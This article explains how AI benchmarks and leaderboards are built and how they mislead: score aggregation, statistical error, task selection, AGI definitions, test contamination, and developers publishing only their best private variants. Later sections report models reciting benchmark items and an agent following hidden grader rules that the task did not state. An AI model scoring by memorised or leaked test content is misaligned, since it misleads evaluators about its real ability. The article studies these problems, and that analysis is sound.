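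If all tests rank the models in the same order, no choice of positive weights can change that order, but one test would have been enough to find it. A suite that covers different abilities will include tests that rank some models differently, and the overall order of those models then depends on the weights.

Later work tries to reduce this problem. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) looks for conditions under which a consistent ranking is possible. It gives up the universality condition, drawing on research into collections of rankings for which majority voting never produces a cycle. *Metritocracy* studies how to choose a small set of benchmarks that represents a large one. One of its requirements is that when a sufficiently large group of benchmarks all place the same model near the top, the smaller set can't omit that result.

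### When is a lead larger than chance?

All these rules take the scores as given, but a test's questions are only a sample of those its makers could have asked. For questions marked right or wrong, the standard error of a score p on n questions is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

GPT-4 scored 15.3% on AGIEval's 118 fill-in-the-blank Gaokao questions, with a standard error of 3.3 points. It scored 47.7% on the 1,000 MATH questions, with a standard error of 1.6 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 9% to 22% for the Gaokao questions and from about 45% to 51% for MATH.

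For a weighted mean of separate tests, the errors combine as

SE(total) = √(w₁²SE₁² + … + wₙ²SEₙ²)

With equal weights, GPT-4's average of 60.0 has a standard error of about 0.6, so chance could easily explain the half-point gaps between Text-Davinci-003's two settings, but not GPT-4's 17-point lead over ChatGPT. That lead ranges from 8 to 30 points across the 20 tasks. If the tasks were a random sample of possible exams, the average lead would have a standard error of about 1.5 and would still be convincing.

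The simple formula assumes that questions are independent. Miller (2024) shows in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that this assumption can be badly wrong. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Accounting for this dependence raised the standard error for an Anthropic model from 0.44 to 1.34. On MGSM, which repeats 250 problems in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled.

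Another correction usually works in the opposite direction. Two models that take the same test tend to find the same questions hard, so part of the luck in their scores cancels out when one is subtracted from the other:

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' results on individual questions. If both standard errors are 1.5 points and r is 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 1.5 points, compared with 2.1 if the correlation is ignored. Testers can calculate r only if they keep the results for each question, which is a good reason to publish those results.

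Miller invents two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show what this does to a leaderboard:

| Test | Questions | Galleon | Dreadnought | Difference | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 65.5 | 63.0 | +2.5 | 0.7 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 83.6 | 86.7 | −3.1 | 2.1 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 75.3 | 78.0 | −2.7 | 1.7 |

Dreadnought wins two of the three tests and leads the unweighted mean by 1.1 points, so it would rank first by either rule. But its lead in the mean has a standard error of about 0.9 points, and the only statistically significant difference is Galleon's win on MATH.

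Miller also works out how many questions a test needs. To detect a true difference of size δ 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ²

where v is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a question. He arrives at 969 questions for a three-point difference and recommends at least 1,000 for new tests. His example contains a slip, since the correlation he assumes gives v = 1/12 instead of 1/9, which would lower the number to about 730. However, it also assumes that testers can remove all randomness from the models' answers. For two models that get about 70% of questions right, with a correlation of 0.5 and one answer per question, the formula gives about 1,800.

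Many of the hardest tests are far smaller than that. GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 questions. Under Miller's other assumptions, the smallest difference a test of that size can reliably detect is about 13 points. Asking each question ten times reduces this to about 7 points. Further repetition helps less and less, because it reduces only the random variation in a model's answers, not the variation that comes from which questions the test contains.

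Small tests can therefore make the ranking at the top of an index uncertain. The hard subset of CritPt has 40 problems and counts for 10% of the current Artificial Analysis index. If a model attempts each problem once and solves 30% of them, the standard error is about 7 points, so this test alone adds roughly 0.7 points of uncertainty to the model's total. Repeated attempts would remove some of that uncertainty. A one-point lead on such an index is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

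Selection also inflates the leader's score. If ten equally good models each had an independent error of 0.6 points, the top one would on average score about 0.9 points above its true level, and the gap between first and last would be about 1.8 points. A test that compares only the top two models, chosen after seeing the results, will overstate the evidence that they differ unless it accounts for the number of candidates.

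On HELM, Perlitz and colleagues redrew the sample of questions many times and found that neighbouring models often swapped places, even with all roughly 65,000 examples. They concluded that "discussing the top model is pointless" on the version they studied. Models two places apart were much easier to separate, and a quarter of the computation was enough to keep the average error rate under 5%. A leaderboard could reflect this by giving a shared rank to models too close to separate.

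## How does the choice of tests shape the result?

A model can rank first under every averaging rule, and by more than chance would explain, because of which tests are counted. A suite's builders decide which abilities it covers, for example coding but not hearing, and which tests measure each ability. When a model comes out, its developer decides which results to publish. Any of these decisions can change a model's total even if its answers stay the same.

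### Six winners from one suite

*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) averaged the scores of 55 models over different subsets of SuperGLUE's eight tasks. Across the 70 possible subsets of four tasks, six different models ranked first, and almost 60 of the 70 rankings disagreed with one another on the top three places. Many of the models were variants of the same design, so their scores were probably close, and some of the differences in ranking may be due to chance.

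The researchers found the same thing in Long Range Arena, a suite for models that process long inputs. Its overall winner did not come first on any of the five tasks, and leaving out one task could put another model on top.

The choice of tasks depends partly on habit, because reviewers ask for results on familiar benchmarks and authors supply them. Dehghani and colleagues found that seven of GLUE's eight tasks require a model to relate two pieces of text, which suits transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. They suggest that an equally reasonable set of tasks might have encouraged other designs.

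Two studies from 2026 seem at first to contradict the lottery. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) repeatedly drew 15 random tasks from each of several agent benchmarks. The resulting rankings correlated at 0.93 on average with the full ranking, at an estimated 82% lower cost. With 30 tasks per benchmark, the correlation was 0.98. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reduced its test to 40 tasks, five for each of eight dimensions, and the ranking of 25 systems barely changed (correlation 0.99).

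But these studies kept every benchmark or dimension and only reduced the number of tasks within each, whereas Dehghani and colleagues dropped whole tasks that each tested something different. A suite may need only a few questions per ability, but that doesn't help decide which abilities to include. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026), a benchmark for classifying brain signals, is closer to the 2021 experiment because it also drops whole tasks. Rankings based on five of its 22 tasks usually had a correlation between 0.67 and 0.99 with the full ranking, depending on which five were used.

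### The moving middle

Suite builders like tests on which current models differ, and GPT-Fathom made this one of its selection criteria. As with whole benchmarks, tasks with a pass rate near 50% reveal the most about which model is better. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) describes the relation between agents' scores on a subset of tasks and on the full benchmark roughly as

subset score = α × full score + β + error

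If α is positive and the error is small, the agents stay in the same order. But their scores and the gaps between them can still change a lot, which matters when measuring progress.

Suppose 100 tasks are ordered by difficulty, and each model solves all of them up to some point. In 2024 the models on sale solve between 20 and 40 tasks, so a builder keeps tasks 21 to 40, the only ones on which their results differ. A model that solves 30 of the 100 tasks scores 50% on this suite. By 2026 the models solve between 60 and 80, so the builder keeps tasks 61 to 80, and a model that solves 70 scores 50%. The typical score is the same, although the typical model solves more than twice as many tasks. Neither suite includes task 95, so their scores can't show how close models are to solving it. The later suite also omits task 30, so it would not show whether a new model fails that task.

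The tasks that almost every system passes may be the ones where a failure would matter most. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* lists 28 tasks as candidates for replacement because at least 95% of the systems passed each one. Twenty-six of them test whether an agent resists unsafe pressure or reports misconduct. Removing them would hardly affect the ranking, but the benchmark could then fail to detect a later model that gave in to such pressure.

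### Do the tests measure what they claim to?

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how researchers build benchmarks. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers, published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, for language model benchmarks. GPT-4o mini screened the 2,189 matches, and 29 experts read the 522 that remained and kept 445. For each benchmark, a reviewer recorded the phenomenon it was supposed to measure, the task, the scoring metric and the claims its authors made. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right number.

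| Feature | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Definition of the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Data from earlier benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Questions chosen at least partly for convenience | 39.3% |
| Exact-match scoring, at least in part | 81.3% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Even when a benchmark defined what it measured, the definition was contested in almost half the cases, as with "harmlessness". Convenience can also bias a test in ways that are easy to miss. The AIME mathematics competition does not allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A benchmark of AIME questions therefore barely tests how well a model handles large numbers. About a fifth of the benchmarks required a special output format, which can make a model fail even when it has the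 right answer.

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders define the phenomenon they want to measure, measure only that, and draw a representative sample of questions. They also advise builders to be open about the weaknesses of reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, study the errors models make, and explain why the test is valid. GSM8K does fairly well by these standards. It is a valid test of school mathematics, but its creators also described it as a probe of reasoning, and some of its difficulty comes from reading comprehension and arithmetic. Bean and colleagues suggest removing the arithmetic by letting models answer with an expression that the scoring program calculates.

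The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers and agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52). The review also gives obscure and famous benchmarks equal weight, and it leaves out tests that companies release without a conference paper, such as AA-Briefcase in the Artificial Analysis index.

### Can any set of tests stand for general ability?

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* argues that no dataset could represent general ability, even if all these faults were fixed. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the world. He finds rooms such as "The Carrot Room", and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

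GLUE is one of the paper's main examples. Its creators informally asked colleagues for ideas, received about 30 proposals, and filtered them mostly by practical criteria such as licences, file formats and whether models still had room to improve. The resulting benchmark does not systematically cover the skills that linguists consider part of understanding a language, such as handling negation. The paper argues that adding more tasks would not solve this problem. It recommends narrow benchmarks for specific uses, along with audits, error analysis and tests designed to find weaknesses. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) likewise argues that narrow benchmarks cannot describe broad capabilities, even in aggregate.

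A suite doesn't have to cover every task, just as a poll of 1,000 people can represent a country. But pollsters know roughly who lives in the country, while nobody has a list of all cognitive tasks to sample from. Suite builders can respond by making narrower claims. An index of office work, for example, could sample from tasks that office workers record over a month. Builders can also check their labels against data, since scores on two reasoning tests should correlate more with each other than with scores on a knowledge test. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies this kind of check to 56 benchmarks. Another option is for builders to take their list of abilities from a theory, which the Grover paper says one would expect of a serious test of general ability.

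### Ten domains from a theory of human intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of ...". It takes its list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of factor analyses of human test results. Each of ten domains is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

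| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Storage is the ability to keep learning, for example to remember next week what a user said today. Retrieval includes not making things up.

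The main advantage of starting from a theory is that it fixes the domains before anyone sees the results. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that nobody can then narrow the list to a system's strengths without openly revising it. On the table's figures, a suite limited to knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning would give GPT-4 45% and GPT-5 90%. A builder who kept only the domains that separate the two models would drop memory storage, retrieval and speed. The scores would then be 29% and 71%, and the gain would grow from 30 points on the full list to 43. The theory keeps memory storage on the list even though both models score zero.

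Hendrycks and colleagues weight the domains equally to reward breadth, so that a model cannot get a high total through mathematics alone. They accept that other weights could be reasonable. The theory doesn't supply weights, and it doesn't fully determine which abilities to test. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the theory has 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) builds another score on the same theory and gives half the total to sensory and motor ability. A model with perfect reasoning but no body would score 50% on that scale, while Hendrycks and colleagues' scale would not deduct anything for the missing body.

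It is also unclear whether a theory of how people differ from one another suits models. The factor analyses of benchmark scores described earlier found between one and five dimensions, but could not detect abilities that all models lack. The forum post *a bad definition of agi* objects that language models lack something most people have, and that this quality is hard to name but plainly missing from GPT-5. If so, a model could in principle score 100 and still lack it.

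The scoring is also fairly loose, because the framework describes tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, and people grade the models by hand. Graders can switch to better tests as they appear, but two graders may disagree, and a 2027 score may be based on different questions from a 2025 score. A third of GPT-5's 30-point gain over GPT-4 comes from vision and hearing, where the graded version of GPT-4 scored zero.

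The sharpest criticism concerns the average. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that it lets excellent mathematics make up for a missing memory. Fourati replaces it with a family of means,

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

where each s is a domain score. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, weak domains count for more, and the formula approaches the geometric mean at p = 0 and gives the harmonic mean at p = −1. Averaging over all values of p from −1 to 1 gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5, for which Fourati uses an ordinary average of 58%.

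These low numbers depend heavily on how the formula treats a zero. Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one millionth to keep the calculation from breaking down. With that floor, the domain scores in the table give GPT-5 a geometric mean of about 15%. Raising the floor to 1%, which hardly changes the description of GPT-5's memory, raises the mean to 39%. Fourati also notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, where it scored 10% to 18% depending on the version. But this match is weak evidence, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a mean over ten domains have no common unit.

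Hendrycks and colleagues largely concede the underlying point. They warn that a system with a total of 90% and no memory storage would have a kind of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

### Choosing tests by their results

Builders can also let the data choose. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, collected results from the official reports of 117 models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They rated 158 benchmarks on three measures, with nearly equal weights:

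- **Discrimination:** how many pairs of models have clearly different scores, and how widely the scores spread.
- **Anti-saturation:** how much room for improvement remains, counting stronger models more and allowing for the recent trend.
- **Impact:** how many models have a published score, again counting stronger models more.

To avoid circular reasoning, they estimated each model's strength from its results on all the other benchmarks.

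| Benchmark | Discrimination | Anti-saturation | Impact | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1 |
| BrowseComp (finding facts online) | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 4 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 16 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 57 |
| HumanEval | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 113 |
| GSM8K | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 140 |

The individual measures are more useful than the rank. AIME 2025 still distinguishes between models and developers report it often, but its scores have little room left to rise. HumanEval has slightly more room, but few developers still use it. The rank also depends on which measures are included, and removing the anti-saturation measure moves one benchmark by 82 places.

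Zhu and colleagues compared five benchmarks in active use with seven widely regarded as saturated. The active group averaged 0.61 on the index and the saturated group 0.23. This gap is reassuring but not surprising, because the index is higher for benchmarks with remaining headroom and current use, and they picked the two groups by the same criteria.

None of the three measures shows whether a benchmark tests the right thing. If a fifth of a test's official answers are wrong, a perfect model would score about 80%, and the index would treat the other 20 points as room for improvement. The impact measure may also reinforce the habits that Dehghani and colleagues described, since a test gains points for being popular and builders who follow the index make it more popular. GPT-5's missing long-term memory would count for little on this measure until developers started to publish scores on tests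 of it.

### Results that developers leave out

The same collection illustrates how patchy published results are. The 117 models' reports contained 416 candidate benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues excluded any with scores from fewer than three models, and only 158 remained after this and other filters. AIME 2025, a common choice, had scores for only 61 of the 117 models.

Selective reporting can make a model appear to lead when it doesn't. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as its rival, and the difference between their scores on each of 20 tests is random, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the developer publishes only the tests its model wins, it will publish about ten results, all correct, with an average lead of 2.4 points. Developers can do something similar by testing several versions privately and entering only the best on a leaderboard. A missing score doesn't prove that a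 developer hid a bad one, though, because a benchmark may be newer than the model, cost too much to run, or need images that the model can't process.

Statistical methods that allow for missing scores, such as the one behind the ECI, don't remove this bias, because they estimate those scores from the published ones. If developers tend to withhold their worst results, the estimates will be too high. Independent testers avoid the problem when they run every model on every test.

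Developers seem to be disclosing less about their models. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures this disclosure, fell from 58 to 40 between recent editions, according to the 2026 AI Index as cited in *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026).

### The models that academics test

Independent research could fill some of these gaps, but much of it tests weaker models. Gringras and Salahshoor searched a database of scholarly work from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning. For each paper, they compared the ECI score of the best model tested with that of the best model available at the time of the test.

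Across the 12,668 papers for which the gap could be calculated, the median was 10.45 ECI points, and it grew by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. At the ECI's trend of about 13 points a year, the median paper was about nine or ten months behind when its authors ran the tests, not counting any delay in publication.

That figure is probably too high for careful studies. Only 18.4% of the papers with a readable full text state when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the dates. In the 746 papers that give a date and test a model with an ECI score, the median gap was 3.52 points, or roughly three months. The gap may be smaller in these papers because the estimated dates for other papers are too late, or because researchers who report dates also choose better models.

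Part of the lag comes from testing a cheaper version, such as GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o was already available. Undisclosed settings add to the uncertainty, since only 21.2% of full-text papers on reasoning models disclose whether reasoning was on. Yet about half of all abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" or language models in general. A reader who reads that "AI" fails at diagnosis may not learn that the study tested a small model with no tools and reasoning switched off.

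A language model extracted most of the audit's information from titles and abstracts, and the search probably captured only about 60% of the relevant papers. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the studies with newer models. A frontier model might fail the same diagnoses, so the audit cannot show how many conclusions would change.

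## How much of the rise in scores comes from overfitting to public tests?

A model's score on a public test can rise because its training prepared it for that particular test. How much of recent progress comes from such preparation depends on the models and the test. It accounted for almost none of the progress of the strongest models of 2024 on grade-school mathematics. Among open models of up to 70 billion parameters, it explained nearly all of the lead that newer models had over older ones on MMLU at equal computing power. Of four base models compared on 20 benchmarks, the one with the highest average was found in November 2026 to be able to recite large parts of several of the benchmarks.

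### Four routes to a higher score

| Route | Example | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Test items in the training data (contamination) | The model has read the questions with their answers | It recites test items that nobody gave it, or does worse on new questions of the same kind |
| Training on similar tasks | The developer adds many multiple-choice questions to the training data | Its lead disappears once every model gets the same practice |
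| Picking the best of many variants by test score | The developer tests 20 versions and publishes the winner | The winner's score drops on a fresh set of questions or votes |
| Tuning to the format or the grader | The model learns a style that graders like | Its score drops when the format or grader changes but the content doesn't |

Contamination is the only one that nearly everyone considers a fault, and it can happen by accident because the questions are on the web. Filters that search training data for exact matches don't reliably prevent it. *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites research in which paraphrased test items got past these filters, and notes that datasets derived from a benchmark can pass on its content.

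A newly written copy of a test can detect memorised answers, but it can't detect practice on similar tasks. A model trained on half a million word problems will do better on both old and new word problems, so its gain isn't overfitting in the strict sense. The gain can still mislead people who compare generations if they take it as a sign that the newer model is better at everything.

### A fresh copy of GSM8K

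In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested for memorised answers with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that imitate GSM8K. The data company Scale AI paid people to write the problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that needed the same number of steps. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the writer's answer, and the team discarded it if the answers differed. The team also matched the size of the answers to those in GSM8K, because models make more errors with large numbers.

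A gap between GSM8K and GSM1k scores is evidence of overfitting only if the two tests are equally hard. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 GSM1k problems, so the new ones may be slightly easier. The team also tested two models whose training data predates GSM8K and found little difference between each model's scores on the two tests. That check is weak because one of the models, GPT-2, solved fewer than 1% of the problems on either test.

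| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd (based on Mistral 7B) | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 |
| Phi-3-medium (128k version) | 86.9 | 82.5 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1 | 92.3 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 |

Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's did better on the old problems than on the new ones at almost every size. The Yi, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored almost the same on both.

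Memorised answers explain practically none of the 80-point rise from GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-3 came out before GSM8K, so its 12% cannot come from memorisation, and GPT-4 scored 92% on unpublished problems.

The gaps for individual models are less certain. Most have a standard error of one to two points, and the gaps change with the prompt. With different worked examples, the gap for Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 6.2 to 2.3 points and Phi-3-medium's disappeared, while the gap for a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 0.5 to 3.5. Math-Shepherd's gap stayed above 7 points.

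To test whether memorization caused the gaps, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the GSM8K test questions. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps although it assigned the questions a fairly low probability. The team suspects that training on synthetic solutions exposed it to the correct reasoning but not the questions. The Llemma models had hardly any gap, even though their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. So a model can overfit without training on the test questions, and training on a few of them doesn't necessarily make it overfit.

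### Why strong models show small gaps

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the leading models' small gaps. The developers may have filtered their training data more carefully, or the models may reason well enough not to need remembered answers. The team prefers the second explanation because Mistral Large had no gap while Mistral's smaller models did, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for only one model.

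A simple calculation supports this. Suppose a model can solve a share p of new problems and has also memorised the answers to a share m of the old ones, regardless of their difficulty. Memory helps only with problems it would otherwise get wrong, so

gap = m(1 − p)

If m is 20%, a model that can solve half the problems gains 10 points. One that can solve 92% gains only 1.6 points, which a test the size of GSM1k could hardly distinguish from zero. A small gap therefore shows that the score isn't much inflated, but the model may still have seen the test.

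The good result on GSM8K is weak evidence about harder tests, because the same leak would add far more points on a benchmark where the best models solve 30% of the problems. People now use benchmarks of that kind to follow progress.

### When every model gets the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, examined practice on similar tasks. From about November 2023, developers' reports began to mention question-and-answer material in the initial training data, or data mixtures that the developers had chosen by benchmark results. The researchers compared 56 base models from before and after that date with the formula

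accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is the computing power used in training, c is the point at which scores begin to rise above the chance level r, and α is how fast they then rise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computing power.

That lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training for each test. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved much more, and the lead shrank to 0.5 points on both tests, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

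They also reproduced the lead artificially by giving only some of the older models a round of this training. Those models then scored 8.6 points higher than the rest on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. The difference disappeared after they trained both groups further.

Changing the question format helps separate practice from memory. In the cloze format, the model doesn't see a list of options, and the tester checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The table gives the newer models' lead in points.

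| Test | Multiple choice | Cloze | Multiple choice, after the same practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| ARC (school science) | 12.0 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 11.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The newer models led only when they had to choose a letter. If they had memorised the answers, they should have led in both formats. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that the newer models were mostly better at answering multiple-choice questions and did not necessarily know more.

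The result for mathematics is harder to interpret. Training on 600,000 problems may teach a model real mathematics, in which case giving every model the same training also removes a real difference in ability. The researchers compare such training to athletes' altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, not to cheating, and recommend giving it to every model before comparing them.

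Some progress remains after the adjustment. Newer models can still score higher because their developers used more computing power, which the formula holds constant. Llama 3 8B also roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which took similar computing power to train but has almost nine times as many parameters and costs far more to run. But the adjustment cut the improvement since November 2023 in the best score for a given amount of computing power to about a sixth on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K.

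The researchers found similar results for 36 chat models, but all the models they tested are from 2024 or earlier. Few outsiders could repeat the experiment on today's leading closed models, because they would need to be able to train them freely.

### Base models that recite the test

The most direct evidence of contamination comes from models reciting test questions from memory. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) gave each of four open base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some went on to write other questions from the same test. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered one HumanEval exercise and then produced the next four in order, with the official solutions and a typo ("examble") from the original.

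The study counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and the reference answer, ignoring differences in spacing and capital letters.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
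| GPQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| AGIEval, English part | 1.9% | 1.6% | 0.9% | 3.8% |

The study marked every leaked item wrong and recalculated the averages to show how much the scores depend on these items. DeepSeek's model fell from 78.0 to 76.5, Hy3 from 79.9 to 78.6, and MiMo from 80.0 to 75.0. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last.

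The adjusted score assumes that ERNIE would have failed every leaked question, so it is not an estimate of what the model can do. On GSM8K, the adjustment lowers ERNIE's score from 91.2 to 17.2. Those 17.2 points come from the 19.9% of problems it did not recite, so it solved about 86% of those, compared with about 92% of the recited ones. On OpenBookQA, the same calculation gives 97% for the problems it did not recite and 99% for the recited ones.

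These figures also don't rule out that test questions in ERNIE's training data raised its scores. If the data contained four-fifths of a test, it probably contained the rest too, and a model can memorize an answer without reproducing the whole item. Only new questions of equal difficulty would show how much of ERNIE's lead doesn't depend on having seen the test.

### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

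Recitation also contributed to the decline of SWE-bench Verified, the best-known programming benchmark. Its 500 problems come from public software projects and have hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company no longer reports scores on the benchmark and notes that the record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

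One reason, unrelated to training, is that some of the problems are faulty. OpenAI asked engineers to review the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. Some tests required a function name that the description didn't mention, and others checked for features that nobody had requested. If nobody could solve these problems honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and models at 81% would already have been close to it.

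The other reason is contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem's description did not mention. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the record's entire gain over six months, though OpenAI doesn't say how many the model solved from memory.

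OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some official fixes, and Gemini did so from little more than a problem's reference number. GPT-5 could see the official fix and might have hinted at it, so a second model checked the strongest cases for hints.

This is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the problems, though it doesn't show how many points they gained as a result. OpenAI says that improvements increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark, but it didn't publish an estimate of how much this inflated scores or a contamination rate for each model.

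SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, showed fewer and milder signs of contamination. But OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the older benchmark "Flawed".

### Agents that know the hidden rules

Newer agent benchmarks have similar problems. Terminal-Bench 4.0, part of the current Artificial Analysis index, also grades with hidden tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites an audit by Schaeffer and Räuker in which the output of the model Kimi K3.1 included rules from those tests in 23% of attempts, although the instructions did not contain them. This never happened with the previous version, Kimi K3. When the auditors changed a task so that it contradicted such a rule, K3.1 kept following the rule.

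The November study repeated part of the audit and found likely cases on 9 of 63 tasks for the newer model and 1 of 63 for the older. A language model did the counting. On one task, which asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, the model listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. These ranges are textbook knowledge, so the model may have guessed them. It is much harder to explain why a model would obey a rule that the task now contradicts unless it had some exposure to the test.

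MaxxBench tests for overfitting by changing the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks. In the study's own runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The changes may also have made the tasks harder, so overfitting may not explain the whole drop. Having people attempt both versions, as GSM1k did, would help separate overfitting from added difficulty.

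### Private variants in Chatbot Arena

Selection can raise a score without any test items in the training data. Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers, converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which is similar to an Elo rating:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two models' scores. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of votes, and one with an 11-point lead wins about 52%.

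*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests and found that some developers could test many unreleased variants and publish only the best result. Meta had 27 private variants in the arena shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

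Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagree about how many points this adds. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported two inconsistent figures, about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 from 20. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that such figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, an amount the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena's own simulation, based on real votes, gives about 11 points for the best of 50 identical variants after 3,000 votes.

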